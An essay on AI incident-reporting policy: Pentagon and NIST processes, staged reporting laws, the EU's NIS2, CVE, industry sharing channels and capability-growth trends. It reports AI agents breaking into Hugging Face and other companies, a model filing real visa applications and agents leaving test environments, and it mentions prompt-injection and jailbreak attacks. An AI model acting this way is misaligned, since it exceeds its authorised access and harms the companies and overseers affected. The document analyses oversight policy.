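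Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was assigned to design a reporting process. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards, is an AI security incident under McGregor's rule. Michael's process would therefore receive reports of both attacks on AI systems and misbehaviour by them, while the key practices mainly cover misbehaviour.

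Michael has suggested that the government could pressure companies without a new law. In an interview, he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers if AI companies did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. This threat could persuade a company that sells its models abroad to report incidents, but export controls would be a crude penalty for filing a report late.

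By mid-November the task force was trying incentives instead. It advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post from a software company. Officials reportedly thought that existing standards for regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing information. McGregor's diagnosis is similar, but he would want a broader remedy, since federal agencies cannot stop private claimants or states from suing, as California did over the Hugging Face break-in.

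Emergent also reports that Michael was still working with AI companies on reporting protocols at that time. He does not appear to have published a finished process by early December, and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that companies still decided how, when and what to report. For now, developers face a demand with no stated penalties, and the existing practices are voluntary.

Developers might also worry about where their reports will go. One of the offices behind the key practices is NIST's AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently asked officials there to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Just as a pilot may be less candid with a regulator, a company may be less candid with a technical agency if it thinks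 its account could reach officials who are threatening export controls.

### What NIST's workshop found

NIST had begun looking at incidents without an attacker before the summer's break-ins became public. Its workshop on 14 May drew more than 400 participants, including people from government, industry and universities. The workshop programme, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, lists one session on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. McGregor spoke in the second.

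Several speakers thought that existing cybersecurity methods would still work with some changes. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that responding to AI incidents was not a new discipline, because the usual planning cycle applied to new assets and new ways of failing. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed that the cycle still applied, but identified four places where AI agents strain it:

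- **Detection:** the signs of trouble may be in the model's reasoning.
- **Containment:** responders have to restrict what an agent has permission to do, because isolating part of a network may not be enough.
- **Recovery:** a company needs evidence for those who oversee it, as well as repaired systems.
- **Investigation:** nobody can reconstruct an event unless the company recorded enough beforehand to reproduce it.

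Suppose an agent has a valid login to a company's cloud storage. Disconnecting the computer it runs on may stop that copy of the agent, but another copy could continue with the same login, so the company would have to cancel the login too. Lambros was discussing attacks, but the same steps would help with an agent that nobody had attacked.

Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University said incident records often lacked details about the systems involved and relied on second-hand accounts. She recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure, along with a confidential way to submit reports.

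Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group, warned against treating information sharing and incident reporting as the same thing. His slides, in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments so that all can learn, and reporting as formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event. The October measures mix the two. The key practices invite companies to share near misses so that others can learn from them, while the task force demands notification and warns of consequences.

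NIST announced the workshop report, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST plans to update its guide to cybersecurity incident response, help model developers prepare, and improve evidence collection and information sharing. It also wants to clarify who is responsible for what among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users. The announcement does not mention the mandatory database that Turri recommended.

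### How much of safety the agencies now cover

Security agencies have arguably begun the second stage early. They now invite reports of incidents with no attacker, including near misses and unauthorised actions outside computer networks. They did so while CISA was short of staff, without waiting for the institutional capacity McGregor considers necessary. NIST's workshop report also covers malfunctions in general, which suggests that some officials are considering more than rogue agents.

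On the other reading, the agencies have added only one narrow class of safety incident. Some familiar cases show how much their definitions would still exclude.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| An Anthropic model files real visa applications | Probably | Probably not |
| A thief's hidden text makes an email assistant forward invoices | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes |
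| A faulty hospital system recommends the wrong doses | Probably not, because it does its assigned task badly | No |
| A companion chatbot encourages a teenager to harm herself | Probably not, unless it counts as an agent that has escaped its operator's limits | No |
| A traffic camera reads a woman's shirt as a number plate | No | No |

The second reading fits these cases better. In a talk at the May workshop, In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, sorted AI incidents into intentional and unintentional ones (In-Q-Tel, 2026). The unintentional group includes unauthorised decisions, discrimination, user error and data drift, in which a system becomes less accurate because the world no longer resembles its training data. The October practices deal mainly with unauthorised decisions, only one of these types.

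This class of incident is also the easiest for security agencies to take on. Investigators can use familiar methods, such as checking logs and access rights, and would rarely need medical expertise. The reports would come mainly from a few large developers that already talk to the government. Handling control incidents well would be only weak evidence that the agencies could handle cases of wrong doses or discrimination.

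Still, the agencies no longer assume that an incident concerns them only if there is a human attacker. Michael's process could cover more than the October practices, since "other issues" has no fixed meaning. But he is designing it for AI companies, so a parent whose child was harmed after talking to a chatbot would still have to rely on the developer to report it.

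## Whether and when a second stage would follow

McGregor would have governments add safety incidents once they have the capacity, while the House bills would postpone deciding whether to collect any incidents until after a study of up to three years. Under either approach, the public accepts a gap in reporting now in return for fuller reporting later. Security agencies took on one class of safety incident in October, but they were reacting to a series of break-ins, not following a plan. Reports of wrong doses and harmful chatbots are much less certain to come next.

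### How a first stage could help or get in the way

A first stage could make the next one cheaper, because the agency would already have staff, a form and a reputation with companies. The first reports would also create demand for more. Hoefer expects standards bodies, insurers and courts to use incident records, for example to find out which controls reduce risk. An insurer that had used reports of attacks on chatbots to set its prices would soon want reports of chatbot accidents too, and might lobby for them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists informing future regulation among the purposes of incident reporting systems.

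But a first stage could also use up the political demand for reporting. After the summer's break-ins, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. The accord may have reduced some of the pressure on Congress to act, though Congress had passed almost no AI legislation before the accord either.

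The other danger is that a system built for security becomes hard to adapt to safety. If an agency hires security analysts, keeps most reports secret and has no field for injuries in its records, each of these choices will be harder to change as the records accumulate. Its security work may also grow until it has no staff to spare for safety.

### How older systems grew

The EU widened its network security rules fairly quickly. A 2016 directive required operators of essential services in seven sectors, such as energy, banking and health, to report incidents that seriously disrupted those services. It also required the European Commission to review the rules and report by May 2021. The Commission proposed a replacement five months before that deadline, partly because countries had been inconsistent in choosing which operators to cover. The new directive, NIS2, became law in December 2022.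 It covers most medium-sized and large companies in 18 sectors, including food and waste management, and lets them report near misses voluntarily.

This is good evidence that a modest start can lead to something bigger, but not that security reporting leads to safety reporting. The 2016 directive already covered outages whatever their cause. Under NIS2, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours and say whether it suspects a malicious act. Both directives, like China's cybersecurity rules, deal with disruption to networks, data and services. They would probably miss a hospital system that ran smoothly while recommending wrong doses. When the EU decided to collect reports of such harm, it wrote a separate duty into the AI Act.

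The United States took far longer. In May 1998, President Clinton issued a directive encouraging industries to set up centres for sharing information about threats, and financial companies opened the first a year later. In 2002, Congress exempted companies' voluntary submissions from public-records requests, and in 2015 it protected companies from lawsuits over sharing. Congress did not require reports across critical infrastructure until it passed CIRCIA in March 2022, and that requirement has still not taken effect.

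The years of voluntary sharing may have helped by giving companies practice and Congress a model for the legal protections in CIRCIA. But Congress acted soon after the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, and those shocks probably mattered more than trust built up over two decades. The sharing centres also acquired an interest in their own survival. When the Trump administration proposed a new centre for AI threats, the technology industry's centre argued for using the existing ones.

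The CVE list has grown almost a thousandfold since 1999 and still contains only vulnerabilities. Growth left no spare capacity for anything else, and NIST eventually had to stop analysing every entry. The narrow scope is also useful, because everyone knows what a CVE number refers to. The list shows that a reporting system can succeed for 27 years without expanding to a new subject. It doesn't prove that a system designed to expand would fail to do so, because nobody ever promised that the CVE list would become an incident database.

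None of the three was originally planned to expand from attacks to accidents, so they are imperfect tests of McGregor's proposal. When lawmakers widened a system, they added more companies and stricter duties, which is easier than covering a new kind of harm.

### What could trigger the expansion

A law can leave expansion to chance or say what should bring it about.

| Trigger | Example | How it can fail |
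|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028 | The agency is not ready and the date slips |
| A capacity test | McGregor's condition, to which he attaches no figures | The agency never passes, or nobody can tell whether it has |
| A review | The EU's 2016 directive | The review has too narrow a remit, or legislators ignore it |
| A major incident | Colonial Pipeline | People get hurt first, and the new rules fit only the last disaster |

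Governments often miss fixed deadlines. CISA missed its deadline for the CIRCIA rule, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the EU's 27 members for failing to write NIS2 fully into national law by October 2024. But a fixed date at least makes it clear when an agency is late, which a test with no numerical threshold does not.

A capacity test is also weak if the agency assesses itself, because an agency that expects more reports but no more money has a strong incentive to find itself unready. Legislators who oppose the second stage can keep the agency unready by withholding the money. A test based on the agency's backlog could also delay the second stage for a very long time. The NVD would have failed such a test continuously since early 2024.

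Reviews worked in the EU because the European Commission could propose laws and wanted to. California's annual review is weaker because it doesn't have to consider which events count as incidents.

A major incident can lead to new reporting requirements quickly. Colonial Pipeline shut its fuel pipeline on 7 May 2021, and within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration had ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks within 12 hours. The agency could do this because it already had the legal power to issue emergency orders. No agency has that power over AI companies in general.

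The Hugging Face break-in shows the other weakness, which is that a recent scandal can shape how agencies define an incident. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) used the case that same month, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, to argue for better information-sharing requirements. By October the agencies had a new category of incident that closely fitted the break-in. If the summer's scandal had been a chatbot that gave thousands of people the wrong medication dose, they might have defined a quite different category.

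### GovAI's case for widening existing laws

In September 2026, GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, proposed a way to widen reporting without waiting for a new system. In the policy brief, Zaheed Kara starts by observing that the public learned of the summer's break-ins through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies the agents had breached, and voluntary disclosures by AI firms. Because California and the EU already required reporting, Kara concludes that their rules have serious gaps.

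Two of the seven recommendations would broaden which events count. Kara would include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face case began in an evaluation, so a law that covers only products on the market could miss a similar incident.

Three more measures would apply after a report. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would get an independent investigation, which EU law doesn't require. Developers would have to preserve specified data so that the logs are still available to investigators. They would also have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that they did so and share the lessons with other companies.

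The brief also calls for more reliable agent attribution, or ways to tell whose agent did something. To encourage early and candid reports, Kara would pilot safe harbours, which give a company some protection when it comes forward. The pilot could itself be staged, with a government trying the protection on a few kinds of report before extending it.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which the largest AI companies support, disagrees about near misses. In a May issue brief, it said that voluntary channels generally suit them better. It worries that broad legal duties would bury the serious cases and make companies less willing to share early warnings. The concern about volume is reasonable, given how common near misses are in other industries. But voluntary channels let companies decide when to report. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that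 Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. A legislature could address both concerns by requiring reports of a few well-defined near misses, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and leaving reports of the rest voluntary.

Kara's changes would greatly improve reporting by frontier developers but would still leave out most other AI failures. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and AI agents also urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. There may be no frontier developer to report what such a worm does. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) goes further, proposing to extend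 Article 73 of the EU AI Act to every type of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest.

### Private channels in the meantime

Companies have begun to share some of this information among themselves. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to do so, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have since taken part in a pilot. They share three kinds of information:

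- weaknesses in frontier models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as the methods of people trying to gain access to the models
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to act by itself

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards or testing their own models. If one company found a jailbreak that worked on several models, the others could block it before anyone published it. A company whose chatbot had deepened a user's depression would have no obvious reason to use the channel.

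The forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but outsiders cannot easily check this. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, wrote last November that details of how the agreement worked in practice were unclear.

The forum wants to admit more companies and to explore sharing information with governments, but it takes no part in mandatory reporting. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. This makes the forum hard to use as a step toward a second stage, because its separation from mandatory reporting keeps members candid but prevents the government from learning what they know.

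A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would reach more companies. The Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of it on 4 August 2026. The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would look for controls that keep failing and publish advice. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's aviation scheme as a precedent and says the exchange should be neutral, so that no single company controls its findings.

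The draft sets deadlines even though membership is voluntary. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary account.

SAFE might cover some accidents despite its focus on security. The Linux Foundation mentions AI systems failing in unexpected ways, and the proposed reviews would look at human operations and monitoring as well as models. If a company's agent paid $40,000 into the wrong account, the company could report it before knowing whether a thief had deceived the agent. The exchange could then gather the mixed cases a government would need to plan a second stage. But SAFE is still a draft, its reports would come from organisations, not patients or parents, and nobody would have to pass anything to an agency.

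Private bodies may also give legislators a reason to wait. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch an AI safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If Congress treats such efforts as a substitute for reporting, it could wait a long time, judging by the history of the sharing centres.

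### A design with measurable gates

A government that still preferred to start with security could write the second stage into the law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers some possible measures. Its criteria for incident reporting include an official channel, a legal duty, coverage of near misses, and arrangements for sharing information. A government can meet all of those on paper, but it is harder to fake another criterion, which is whether the government has published records of how it handled specific incidents.

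The following design is illustrative, and its figures are invented. An agency starts by collecting reports of attacks. Congress authorises the money for both stages at the outset. The agency accepts any accident reports that arrive by mistake, counts them and uses them for practice. As Sidhu and colleagues recommend, each report is marked as initial, follow-up or final, and its facts are marked as known, estimated or unknown. This lets staff reclassify a case when they learn more. An outside auditor checks four gates after 18 months.

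| Gate | Threshold | Result at 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Staff sort new reports within five working days | 90% | 94% |
| Two analysts independently give a practice accident the same severity | 80% | 61% |
| Confidential reports leak | None in a year | None |
| Full analyses lead to a warning or a repair | 50% | 57% |

The agency has passed three gates and failed the one that matters most for accidents. It would have looked ready if the auditor had tested only its work on attacks. A pure capacity test would now delay all accident reporting until the analysts agreed more often. That might never happen, since even specialists in software vulnerabilities seldom gave identical ratings when NIST's inspector general tested them.

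The law therefore also sets deadlines. After 24 months, the agency must accept reports of deaths and hospital admissions, which require little judgement about severity. It must accept reports of other accidents once it passes the remaining gate or after 36 months, whichever comes first. Only Congress can postpone a deadline. It can do so once, for up to six months, and only after the auditor has published the results.

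A future Congress could still repeal the law or cut the funding, but it would have to do so openly. Under McGregor's proposal or H.R. 9333, the second stage could fail to happen without anyone deciding against it.

### What could change during a three-year study

Delay also does more harm when the technology is changing quickly. METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

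Suppose H.R. 9333 became law in January 2027 and NIST took the full three years to report. If the trend held, time horizons would double ten times in those 36 months, growing by a factor of 1,024. The table compares this with a faster and a slower rate, starting from a time horizon of 27 hours and counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth | Time horizon at the end |
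|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 12.3 | About 5,000 times | About 70 years of full-time work |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1,024 times | About 14 years |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times | Just over five weeks |

The result is very sensitive to the rate, which depends partly on the test. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). Nobody knows whether any of these trends will last three years, and a model that can do longer tasks will not necessarily cause more harm.

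Even so, definitions could go out of date before NIST delivered them. A group that met in the first year might recommend that staff read the agent's complete log after an incident. That is sensible when the agent's task would take a person 27 hours, but no team could read the complete log of a task that would take a person 14 years. The rule would then have to cover automated searches of the log and how far to trust them.

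Shortening the study would have limited benefit, because at the rate METR estimates, time horizons would still grow tenfold in a single year. NIST could do more by collecting a few hundred accident reports during the study. Participants could then test each definition on recent cases and revise it as the cases changed.
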